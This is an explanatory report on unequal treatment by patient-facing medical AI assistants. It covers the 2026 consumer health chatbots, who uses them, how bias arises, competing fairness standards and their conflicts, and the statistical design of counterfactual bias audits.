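# Discrimination and equal treatment in patient-facing medical AI

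## Patient-facing assistants and the concern about unequal treatment

A patient-facing assistant is an AI system that answers health questions from patients or the public, whether a technology company or a hospital offers it. Most are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. People ask them what a rash might be, what a blood result means, or whether chest pain needs urgent care.

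The concern is that an assistant may give two people with the same illness different advice because of who they are or appear to be. Some of the traits that might affect its advice, such as race, sex, age or disability, are protected characteristics, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. Others, such as a low income or an unusual way of writing, are mostly not protected.

Much of the advice is triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the condition warrants, and over-triage is advising more. Researchers usually measure both with vignettes, which are short written patient cases used to test clinicians or models. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which tests how well 11 language models triage, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergency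 vignettes and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. OpenAI reports far better performance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, told reporters in July 2026 that the latest models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time. The two sets of numbers come from different test cases, so they don't show which is closer to everyday performance. Both are also averages over all patients, and a good average can hide a group whose emergencies the system misses more often.

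### The products of 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and tested it with a limited group. In July, it began opening a revised version to adults in the United States on free and paid plans (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can link Apple Health and medical records from supported US hospital systems, but they don't have to link anything to ask a health question. The January version had a separate space for health, but people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. ChatGPT can therefore now use linked data in any conversation, with the user's permission.

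Microsoft's rival product, Copilot Health, works in much the same way, but fewer people can use it. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* limits the preview to US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365, and there is no Android version yet. Anthropic lets subscribers connect lab results, health records and wearable data to its assistant, Claude, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Amazon's Health AI belongs to One Medical, the company's chain of primary care clinics, and can refer a patient with worrying symptoms to care. TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?* called this feature unique among the early 2026 launches.

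The same companies sell separate tools to clinicians. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) directs hospitals and doctors to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which support compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It describes the consumer product as not intended for clinical use, diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic's professional tools connect to a federal database of insurance coverage rules, to diagnosis codes and to the medical literature. For fairness, the most important difference is who reads the answer. A doctor can examine the patient and ignore an odd suggestion. No clinician reviews the consumer answers as they go out, as Epstein Becker Green point out, and the person reading may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong. Patients also leave out details that a clinician would include, and they write much more about themselves than a clinician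 would.

### Who uses them, and why

OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, up from 230 million in January 2026. Microsoft reports well over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. These figures cannot be added or compared because OpenAI is counting people and Microsoft is counting questions.

Surveys provide firmer figures for the United States. A February and March poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, which found that 34% ever use chatbots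 for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

The makeup of this group depends partly on which survey question is used. In the Pew data, 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. By race and ethnicity, the shares are 29% for White adults, 35% for Black adults, 39% for Hispanic adults and 56% for Asian adults (English speakers only). KFF asked about monthly use and found much less variation by income, with about three in ten in every bracket. Its earlier poll found no difference by race or insurance in who had asked chatbots about physical health, but 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had asked about mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. People without insurance asked about mental health roughly twice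 as often as people with it.

Users are not mainly poor, but their reasons for use differ by income. Of the users KFF surveyed, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason. About one in five said the same of the cost of seeing a provider, rising to one in three among those with household incomes under $40,000. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. Biased advice would do the most damage among people who don't follow up, who are disproportionately young.

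### How a model comes to treat patients differently

None of these products needs a rule about race or sex in order to treat people differently by race or sex. At each step of an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word given all the text before it:

P(next word | everything in the conversation so far)

Any detail in a conversation can change the assistant's answer, including the patient's sex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a description of a racing heart, the word "anxiety" has a probability of 10% when the writer is a man and 20% when the writer is a woman. Over many conversations, the assistant will tell more women than men that they are probably anxious, and some of those women will have a heart condition. The same mechanism sometimes produces medically sound adjustments, since pregnancy, age and sex do change which illnesses are likely.

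The probabilities come from the training text, which includes textbooks, journal articles, patient forums and old clinical guidance. This text describes real differences in disease between groups of people, but it also contains long-standing errors about those groups. Companies then train the model further on judgements of its answers. OpenAI, for instance, works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic scenarios and detailed criteria for a good response. This training can suppress bad associations, most reliably when someone has thought to look for them.

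Patients may state details about themselves, as in "I'm a 60-year-old Black man with diabetes." A model can also infer such details from proxies, which are details that stand in for other traits. A first name suggests sex, a mention of a free clinic suggests income, and grammar may suggest schooling or a first language. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models ordinary Reddit posts and asked them to guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Models can also form such estimates without being asked. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) extracted an estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class from an open chatbot's internal activity, and when they altered the estimate, the chatbot's answers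 changed. Deleting a patient's stated race from a question therefore does not guarantee that race has no effect on the reply.

Stored memory allows details from earlier conversations to affect later answers. OpenAI's assistant can create memories from health conversations, though it does not create them directly from linked records. Someone who mentions losing a job in March and asks about headaches in June may get an answer that takes the job loss into account, even if they don't mention it again. Copilot Health keeps a Health Profile that can include age, sex and medical history and draws on it where relevant; users can edit it or switch it off. Microsoft keeps these conversations separate from the rest of Copilot, whereas OpenAI has moved toward less separation. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using linked data. Since September, new connections follow the user's general setting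 for add-ons, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it.

Linked medical records give the assistant facts the patient might forget, such as a drug that interacts with another, and this will improve the advice for many people. The records can also include other people's opinions of the patient. *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun et al., 2022) searched more than 40,000 clinical notes at a Chicago medical centre for words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated", and found that the odds of having one in their notes were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. A model that reads such a note cannot independently check whether the label was fair.

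### How fairness became a concern

Medical algorithms became a matter of public argument through a case that did not involve a chatbot. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing time and closer follow-up. The software did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

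The software used cost as a proxy for need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in spending than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had a harder time getting care. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with their actual illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

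The remedy was fairly simple. Working with the developer on national data, the researchers changed the target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. By then the tool had spread widely. *Bombshell Stanford study finds ChatGPT and Google's Bard answer medical questions* (Burke and O'Brien, 2023) puts its reach at 70 million patients. The industry's progress since then was still an open question in June 2026, when KFF released a podcast episode on it with Obermeyer, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

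In kidney medicine the use of race was deliberate. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. A formula that became standard after 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for any patient recorded as Black. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at an estimate of 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given 20.9, and had to get sicker before waiting time could start to build up.

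In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The US transplant network barred the old race adjustment the following year, then required hospitals to correct past waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had been credited with additional waiting time, an average of two years each. Removing race ended one inequality, but the new formula still errs differently by group. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) found that it underestimated kidney function by about 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others.

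Textbooks and web pages from past decades still contain the old formula, and language models learned from them. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Some questions invited a racial answer, such as how to calculate lung capacity for a Black man. All four chatbots produced debunked claims about kidney function, lung capacity or skin thickness, and some answers included invented race-based equations. ChatGPT and GPT-4 repeated the muscle-mass explanation for creatinine.

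Adam Rodman, a physician who had tested GPT-4 at a Boston hospital, praised the study for identifying the models' weaknesses. But he objected, in Burke and O'Brien's report, that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. That may have been a fair point about doctors in 2023, but it is weaker for patients. In KFF's March poll, a fifth of US adults had used AI to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses.

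OpenAI and Google replied at the time that they were working to reduce bias. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, so the 2023 results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make the same mistakes. Omiye and colleagues asked chatbots for facts about race, but did not test whether a Black patient who describes chest pain gets different advice from a White patient who describes it in the same words. Later audits of current models set out to measure this.

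## What equal treatment can mean: the same advice, the same accuracy or the same benefit

A test for unequal treatment has to distinguish justified differences in advice from unjustified ones. If two people ask an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache and one of them is seven months pregnant, that person should get a different answer, because ibuprofen can harm a baby late in pregnancy. But if two people describe the same crushing chest pain and one mentions being Black, it would be wrong to tell only the other, who is White, to call an ambulance. Most of the tests that researchers have proposed require the same advice whoever is asking, the same accuracy in every group, or the same benefit to health, and an assistant can meet one of these standards while failing the others.

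### The same advice

The most intuitive standard compares a patient with an imaginary twin who sends the same message but has a different identity. Both should get the same advice:

P(advice | message, identity = a) = P(advice | message, identity = b)

A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so two patients who differ only in a trait such as race should get each possible answer equally often. For example, the model should tell a 55-year-old with chest pain and sweating to call an ambulance as often when he describes himself as Black as when he describes himself as White. A counterfactual audit tests this by changing one detail about the patient and checking whether the advice changes.

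The standard takes its name, counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, whose definition is more demanding:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the system's output, A is the protected characteristic and X is everything else known about the person. Ŷ(A←a′) is the output the person would have got had their characteristic been a′ instead of a. The imagined change includes everything the characteristic causes. If someone lost a job and its health insurance because of discrimination, the imagined version of that person still has both. An audit that changes only one word of a message leaves out these further changes, so a model can pass the audit without meeting the definition.

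The full definition is hard to apply to a medical assistant because someone first has to choose which imagined world to compare with the real one, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) calls such definitions nearly impossible to put into practice, partly because it is unclear what it means for race or gender to be a cause. The most direct way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that the protected characteristic does not affect, but an assistant that followed this rule literally would have to ignore pregnancy, because pregnancy depends on sex. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some effects of the protected characteristic, but someone then has to decide which ones.

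### The same accuracy

Error-rate parity compares whole groups of patients. It requires an assistant to miss emergencies, and to raise false alarms, equally often in every group:

P(no warning | emergency, Group A) = P(no warning | emergency, Group B)

P(warning | no emergency, Group A) = P(warning | no emergency, Group B)

If the assistant fails to advise 10% of men who are having a heart attack to seek urgent care, its failure rate for women who are having one should also be 10%.

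An assistant can pass every word-swap audit and still be less accurate for some patients than for others. For example, it may respond identically to men and women who report the same symptoms, but recognize heart attacks without chest pain poorly. It will then miss more heart attacks in whichever sex has more without chest pain.

Which error matters most depends on the harm it does. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, recommend equal detection rates where a missed case means missed care, and equal false-alarm rates where a false alarm leads to something harmful, such as an unnecessary biopsy. They also describe how measured accuracy could mislead in a model that decides which patients with chest pain should go straight to a team that examines the heart's arteries. If doctors used to refer too few Black women, a model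 that matches the old records will score well and keep referring too few. They suggest that equal referral rates may be a better target here than equal accuracy, though this could mean more unnecessary procedures.

Calibration concerns what a warning is worth to the person who receives it. A warning should be right equally often in each group:

P(emergency | warning, Group A) = P(emergency | warning, Group B)

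If six in ten of the women the assistant sends to an emergency department need to go, the same should be true of the men it sends. This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV, and researchers call the requirement that it be equal across groups predictive parity. Predictive parity applies to yes-or-no warnings, while calibration applies to systems that give probabilities. Among patients told they have a 20% risk, 20% should have the disease, whatever their group. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that clinicians may learn to dismiss alerts about a group if those alerts are often wrong, and patients could well do the same with warnings about themselves.

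### The same benefit

Accurate advice does not always lead to better health. The recommended treatment may work less well in one group, or patients may be unable to get it. The third standard therefore compares the health that each group gains from the assistant:

Average(health with the assistant − health without it | Group A) = Average(health with the assistant − health without it | Group B)

Equal benefit means that if the assistant prevents five strokes per 10,000 English-speaking users with high blood pressure, it should prevent five per 10,000 Spanish-speaking users with the same condition. Rajkomar and colleagues treat this as the weaker form of equal outcomes; the stronger form also requires any existing gap in health between the groups to shrink. They consider equal outcomes the most important part of fairness but the hardest to predict before a system is in use. Nobody can observe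 the same patient both with and without the assistant, so measuring the benefit usually takes a trial.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, apply the idea to individual decisions. They define the benefit of a treatment, written Δ, as the increase it brings in a patient's chance of a good outcome, given what the decision-maker knows about the patient:

Δ = P(good outcome if treated | patient's details) − P(good outcome if untreated | patient's details)

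A policy has what they call benefit fairness if patients who stand to gain equally are equally likely to get the treatment, whatever their group:

P(treated | Δ = δ, Group A) = P(treated | Δ = δ, Group B), for every value δ

In triage, this means that two patients who stand to benefit equally from going to hospital should be equally likely to be sent there.

Their invented example of cancer surgery shows that benefit fairness can be far from equal accuracy. At each level of severity, surgery helps men and women equally, and the surgeons operate on everyone above the midpoint of the severity scale, which satisfies benefit fairness. But the men tend to have more severe disease, so 75% of men and 25% of women have surgery. Among the patients whom surgery would save, the surgeons operate on seven in eight men but only half of the women. The surgeons can judge only by severity, and a larger share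 of the women who could be saved fall below the midpoint.

### Why the standards conflict

A second conflict follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people consult an assistant, and 200 people in Group A and 100 in Group B have an emergency. The assistant catches 90% of the emergencies in each group, and 60% of its warnings in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
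| True emergencies | 200 | 100 |
| Emergencies caught (90%) | 180 | 90 |
| All warnings (60% of them right) | 300 | 150 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 |
| People without an emergency | 800 | 900 |
| Share of those people who get a false alarm | 15% | 6.7% |

People with nothing urgent are more than twice as likely to be sent to hospital if they are in Group A, even though the assistant detects emergencies equally well in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable.

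The reason is clearer in symbols. Let N be the number of people in a group and p the share of them with an emergency. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of emergencies that the assistant catches, and let PPV be the share of warnings that are right. The assistant then catches TPR × p × N emergencies. Since these make up a share PPV of all its warnings, it gives TPR × p × N / PPV warnings in total. A share (1 − PPV) of those are false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N people without an emergency gives the false-positive rate, or FPR:

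FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false-alarm rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.15 for Group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.067 for Group B. Because the groups differ in p, their false-alarm rates must differ if their PPV and TPR are equal.

Each way of closing the gap has a drawback. The developer could let Group B's false alarms rise to 15%, but then only 40% of Group B's warnings would be right. It could cut Group A's false alarms to 6.7% while keeping 60% of its warnings right, but the assistant would then catch 80 of Group A's 200 emergencies instead of 180. Or it could make the assistant better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases in Group A. That would help Group A, but 77% of Group A's warnings would be right, compared with 60% of Group B's, so the standards would still conflict.

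Chouldechova derived this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. The error rates had to differ because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

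Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities, with medical testing as one of their examples. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and average scores to be equal across groups, both among people with the condition and among people without it. A system can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The limit also applies to human judgement, such as a triage nurse's estimates of risk.

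These proofs are no justification for an assistant that misses more emergencies in one group, because equal detection and equal PPV are compatible, as the worked case shows. The gap in false-alarm rates can also be small. If 11% of Group A and 10% of Group B had emergencies, the false-alarm rates would be 7.4% and 6.7%. The proofs don't settle which standard to relax, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. For triage, there is a good case for prioritizing equal detection, since a missed heart attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary trip. That case is weaker for patients who would have to pay for the trip themselves.

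Kusner and colleagues respond to the conflict differently, arguing that a fair system should not base its decisions on an outcome that a protected characteristic helps cause. This may make sense for loans, where past discrimination can affect who defaults. It works poorly in emergencies, because someone having a stroke needs an ambulance whatever caused the stroke.

Equal error rates can also conflict with benefit. Coots, Linn and colleagues show this in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* using lung-cancer screening, where a scan is worth its costs and risks only for people whose chance of cancer is above about 2%. Applying that cut-off to everyone misses 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. To miss about 15% in every group, screening would have to start at a risk of 1.1% for Hispanic people and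 2.3% for Black people. Many low-risk Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would lose scans likely to help them. This argument assumes that the risk estimates are right for every group. If they are too low for Hispanic people, the 44% reflects a real failure, and the remedy is a better risk calculator.

### When a difference is warranted

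A difference in the advice patients receive is warranted if medical evidence or their actual circumstances justify it. Circumstances can include what a patient can afford, although adjusting advice to poverty creates its own problems. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives one of the simpler examples: an algorithm should take skin tone into account when it screens for skin cancer, but skin tone should not affect a patient's access to care or its quality.

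Pregnancy is the clearest case, because it is a fact about the patient's body and not a generalisation about a group. A severe headache with blurred vision late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and needs urgent assessment. But patients don't always mention that they are pregnant. An assistant that assumes every woman of 30 might be pregnant will fill its answers with irrelevant warnings, and one that never considers pregnancy will sometimes give dangerous advice. It can avoid both problems by asking when the answer would change its advice. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical language models, marks an answer as faulty if it stereotypes patients or if its advice is unsafe for a relevant group, such as pregnant patients.

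Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to have an attack without it, and more often report nausea, breathlessness or pain in the back or jaw. An assistant therefore has good reason to take those symptoms seriously in a woman. Heart attacks are less common in middle-aged women than in men of the same age, but an assistant should not treat a woman's crushing chest pain as less urgent, because it is risky enough in either sex to justify an ambulance. A difference in risk warrants different advice only when it is large enough to change the best course of action.

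Ancestry is a better guide to medical advice when it is specific. About one in 40 people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent carries a harmful BRCA mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. That is several times the rate in the general population, so there is good reason to bring up genetic testing earlier with these patients. Sickle cell disease is more common in people whose ancestors came from places where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa but also parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. An assistant that checks for it only in Black patients will miss it in some Greek and Indian patients. Race is even less precise when it stands in for living conditions. Coots and colleagues note that in lung-cancer models it is a proxy for factors such as exposure to carcinogens and access to care.

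A direct measurement can sometimes replace race as a proxy. The old race adjustment for kidney function applied the same correction to a muscular athlete and a frail 80-year-old of the same race. According to Coots and colleagues, adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives roughly accurate estimates across groups without using race.

For transgender patients, relying on recorded sex can lead to the wrong advice. A trans man who still has a cervix needs cervical screening, but an assistant given only "male" may never mention it. Most trans women still have a prostate, and those who have taken oestrogen for years may also need breast screening. It helps to know which organs the patient has, what surgery they have had and which hormones they take. If a patient changes "woman" to "man" in a message but still has a cervix, the screening advice should stay the same.

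In most of these cases the trait is a reason to ask a question. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) looks at how language models portray patients on sensitive subjects such as abortion. The experts quoted in it also used age and reproductive history mainly to decide what to ask next, and were more cautious about broad categories such as race and education. The models had portrayed Black personas as more worried about other people's judgement. One expert warned that pressing a patient about a worry they don't have could make them feel they ought to have it.

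### Why ignoring identity can do harm

Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately do not recommend trying to avoid these problems by removing race, sex and similar details from a model's input, because models can still infer the missing traits from proxies and because removing information can make predictions worse for everyone.

How much worse a risk model gets without race varies from case to case. Coots and colleagues used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to build two simple diabetes-risk models, one with race and ethnicity and one without. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people, so some Asian people who needed a blood test would not have been offered one. Yet both models made the same recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the others were close to the cut-off, where a test makes little difference. By a simplified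 measure of costs and benefits, including race improved the overall result by only 0.2%. Coots and colleagues leave open whether a gain of that size is worth the risk of reinforcing the idea that race is biological.

Language models can also ignore identity when it matters, even when it is included in the input. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. One concerned the US military draft, which applies only to men. Across ten models, they found that this ability is separate from other kinds of fairness and that common methods for reducing bias can make it worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often identify the relevant differences but default to treating everyone alike because it is easier. Having models identify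 any relevant difference before deciding improved performance on four benchmarks. This is encouraging for medical use, but a model that answers the draft question correctly may still overlook a patient's pregnancy in a long conversation about back pain.

### The levelling-down objection

An assistant can reach parity between groups by getting worse for one group. In the worked case, one way to equalise false alarms was to let the assistant miss another 100 emergencies in Group A, which would not have helped anyone in Group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and usually illustrate it by pointing out that nobody would blind the sighted to make them equal to the blind.

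Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods level down, reducing the gap between groups by making every group worse off or by making only the better-served group worse off. A large study of clinical prediction models gives this concern some support. Pfohl (2020) found that penalising the models for differences between groups made their predictions worse overall and caused new differences in calibration between the groups.

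Looking only at the gap between groups can also hide an improvement. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, a fairness method raised detection among people over 50, the worst-served group, by 22 percentage points, while detection among people under 30 fell by six. The largest gap between any two age groups grew from 10 points to 22, so the method failed when judged by parity.

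How much a gap should count is a moral question. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* illustrates this with a hypothetical eye-screening program. Human graders catch 90% of serious diabetic eye disease in every ethnic group. The program catches 97% in one group and 100% in all the others. A strict egalitarian would reject the program because it creates an inequality. A moderate egalitarian might allow it but would consider the gap a wrong that the developer has a duty to reduce. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could accept it because it also catches more disease in the group it serves less well.

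Few people would withhold the program from everyone, and *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* makes the same point with a real algorithm for breast cancer. It argues that most people would find it unacceptable to withhold the algorithm from tens of thousands of women because it does not yet work for the small number of men with the disease. It also considers a serious objection, which is that the delay adds to an existing disadvantage when the group that has to wait has already suffered historic injustice. Another reason to track gaps between groups is practical. A company that has to report only its average can keep improving its assistant for the patients who are easiest to serve without ever improving it for the others.

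*The ideal of equal health revisited* takes the middle position that levelling down is never good but equality often is, and should be weighed against other goals. Researchers have proposed several ways to build this into a system. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible, instead of making all the rates equal. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, suggests that this approach may suit diagnosis better than parity because it fits the medical duty to help and not to harm. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) trains models to narrow gaps between groups only as far as possible without unnecessary harm to any group. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) goes further and defends algorithms that work better for traditionally disadvantaged groups,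 even though these algorithms fail the usual parity tests.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards, which they call minimum rate constraints. A regulator or hospital might require an assistant to catch at least 90% of emergencies in every group. If the assistant falls short in one group, its developer has to improve it for that group and gains nothing by making it worse for others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines a minimum for each group with a preference for equality above that minimum, a combination that also rules out levelling down.

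A minimum detection rate also needs a limit on false alarms, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would catch every emergency. Testing against that minimum requires enough emergencies from each patient group. If the test data include only 20 from a small language group, each missed case lowers the group's detection rate by five percentage points, and an assistant could pass or fail a 90% minimum by chance.

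## Does advice change when the patient's race or sex is stated?

Counterfactual audits of medical advice have produced conflicting results. One of the largest found that models changed their recommendations for many groups of patients, while a detailed audit of pain treatment in November 2026 found almost no effect of race or sex. A test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule one out. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers ran the tests and what they asked the models to decide.

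### How an audit works

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested language models on six cases of acute pain that they had drafted with a language model's help. In one, a 38-year-old has had sudden pain in the left flank for three hours, has vomited twice and can't sit still, which suggests a kidney stone. The researchers told each model to act as an emergency physician, rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10, and choose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

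Young and Matthews then changed the patient's race and sex and kept every other word the same. The kidney-stone patient was a White man in one version and a Black woman in another, and the full set covered four races and two sexes. In a second round, they replaced these labels with a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington.

Researchers give the model each version of the question several times because its answers vary from run to run. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when the question stays the same. For Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, 17% of pairs of answers to an identical question disagreed about whether to give a strong opioid. When the patient's identity changed, 19% disagreed. Reporting only the 19% would make the model look far more biased than the evidence supports.

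Few audits measure how often answers change for reasons unrelated to the patient's race or sex. A triage audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. Other researchers have measured noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models making clinical decisions, so a rate near 9.9% could be entirely noise.

Finally, for each case, the researchers subtract the reference patient's result (here, the White man's) from each other patient's result, then average the differences across cases. They also calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if identity had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. But researchers who make 1,000 comparisons in an audit can expect about 50 such results by chance alone, so they have to correct for the number of comparisons.

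The Holm method, a common correction for multiple comparisons, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Google's Gemma 3, for example, rated pain 0.12 points higher for patients with a Hispanic woman's name than for those with a White man's name, with a p-value of 0.015. This was the smallest of seven p-values, so it was multiplied by seven, giving about 0.10, which is not significant.

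### Little difference in pain treatment

Pain is a natural place to look for bias because doctors have no objective test for it, and human clinicians have a record of bias in judging it. Young and Matthews describe an experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed the claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

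Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models in more than one configuration, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. Most of these also answered 50 further cases written by a clinician. From 58,080 answers, they made 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

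Six differences were significant after a milder correction applied within each configuration. In all six, the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

This is good evidence that these models rate pain about equally across race and sex. On the clinician-written cases, no group's average rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the margins of error were wide enough that some gaps in how often a model offered one could be as large as 16 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same White man, the share of answers recommending the higher of two opioid doses ranged from 6% to 93%, depending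 on the model.

In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain score in each case. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, whoever the patient was. This could protect patients who report severe pain to an assistant from the doubt they might meet in a clinic, but it would not help those who play their pain down.

### How many answers are enough

An audit that finds no difference is reassuring only if it was large enough to find one. For two independent sets of answers, the number needed in each group is approximately:

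n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, such as the shares of Black and White patients whom the assistant sends to hospital, and d is the gap between them. The 1.96 limits false findings to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if it exists. Suppose the assistant sends about half of all patients to hospital and the researchers want to detect a gap of three percentage points. Each p(1 − p) is then about 0.25:

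n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 answers per group

If a million people in one group asked an assistant about an emergency, a three-percentage-point gap in detection would mean 30,000 more missed emergencies.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can reliably detect. With 480 answers per group:

d = 2.80 × √(0.5 / 480) ≈ 0.09, or nine percentage points

An audit of this size would miss a real gap of five points about two times in three.

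Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. In a counterfactual audit, the Black patient and the White patient have the same illness, so researchers can compare the two answers to each case. This removes the variation in advice caused by differences in illness, which is most of the variation. The smallest detectable gap becomes 2.80 × s/√n, where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For yes-or-no advice, s² is roughly the share of pairs in which the two answers differ.

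| Share of pairs with different answers | Pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap | Gap detectable with 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pairing gives no benefit) | 4,360 | 9.0 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 5.7 points |
| 10% | 870 | 4.0 points |

Some researchers also pair answers by seed, a number that sets the model's random choices. Young and Matthews found that this helped less than expected, with no benefit in half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including all of those with reasoning switched on.

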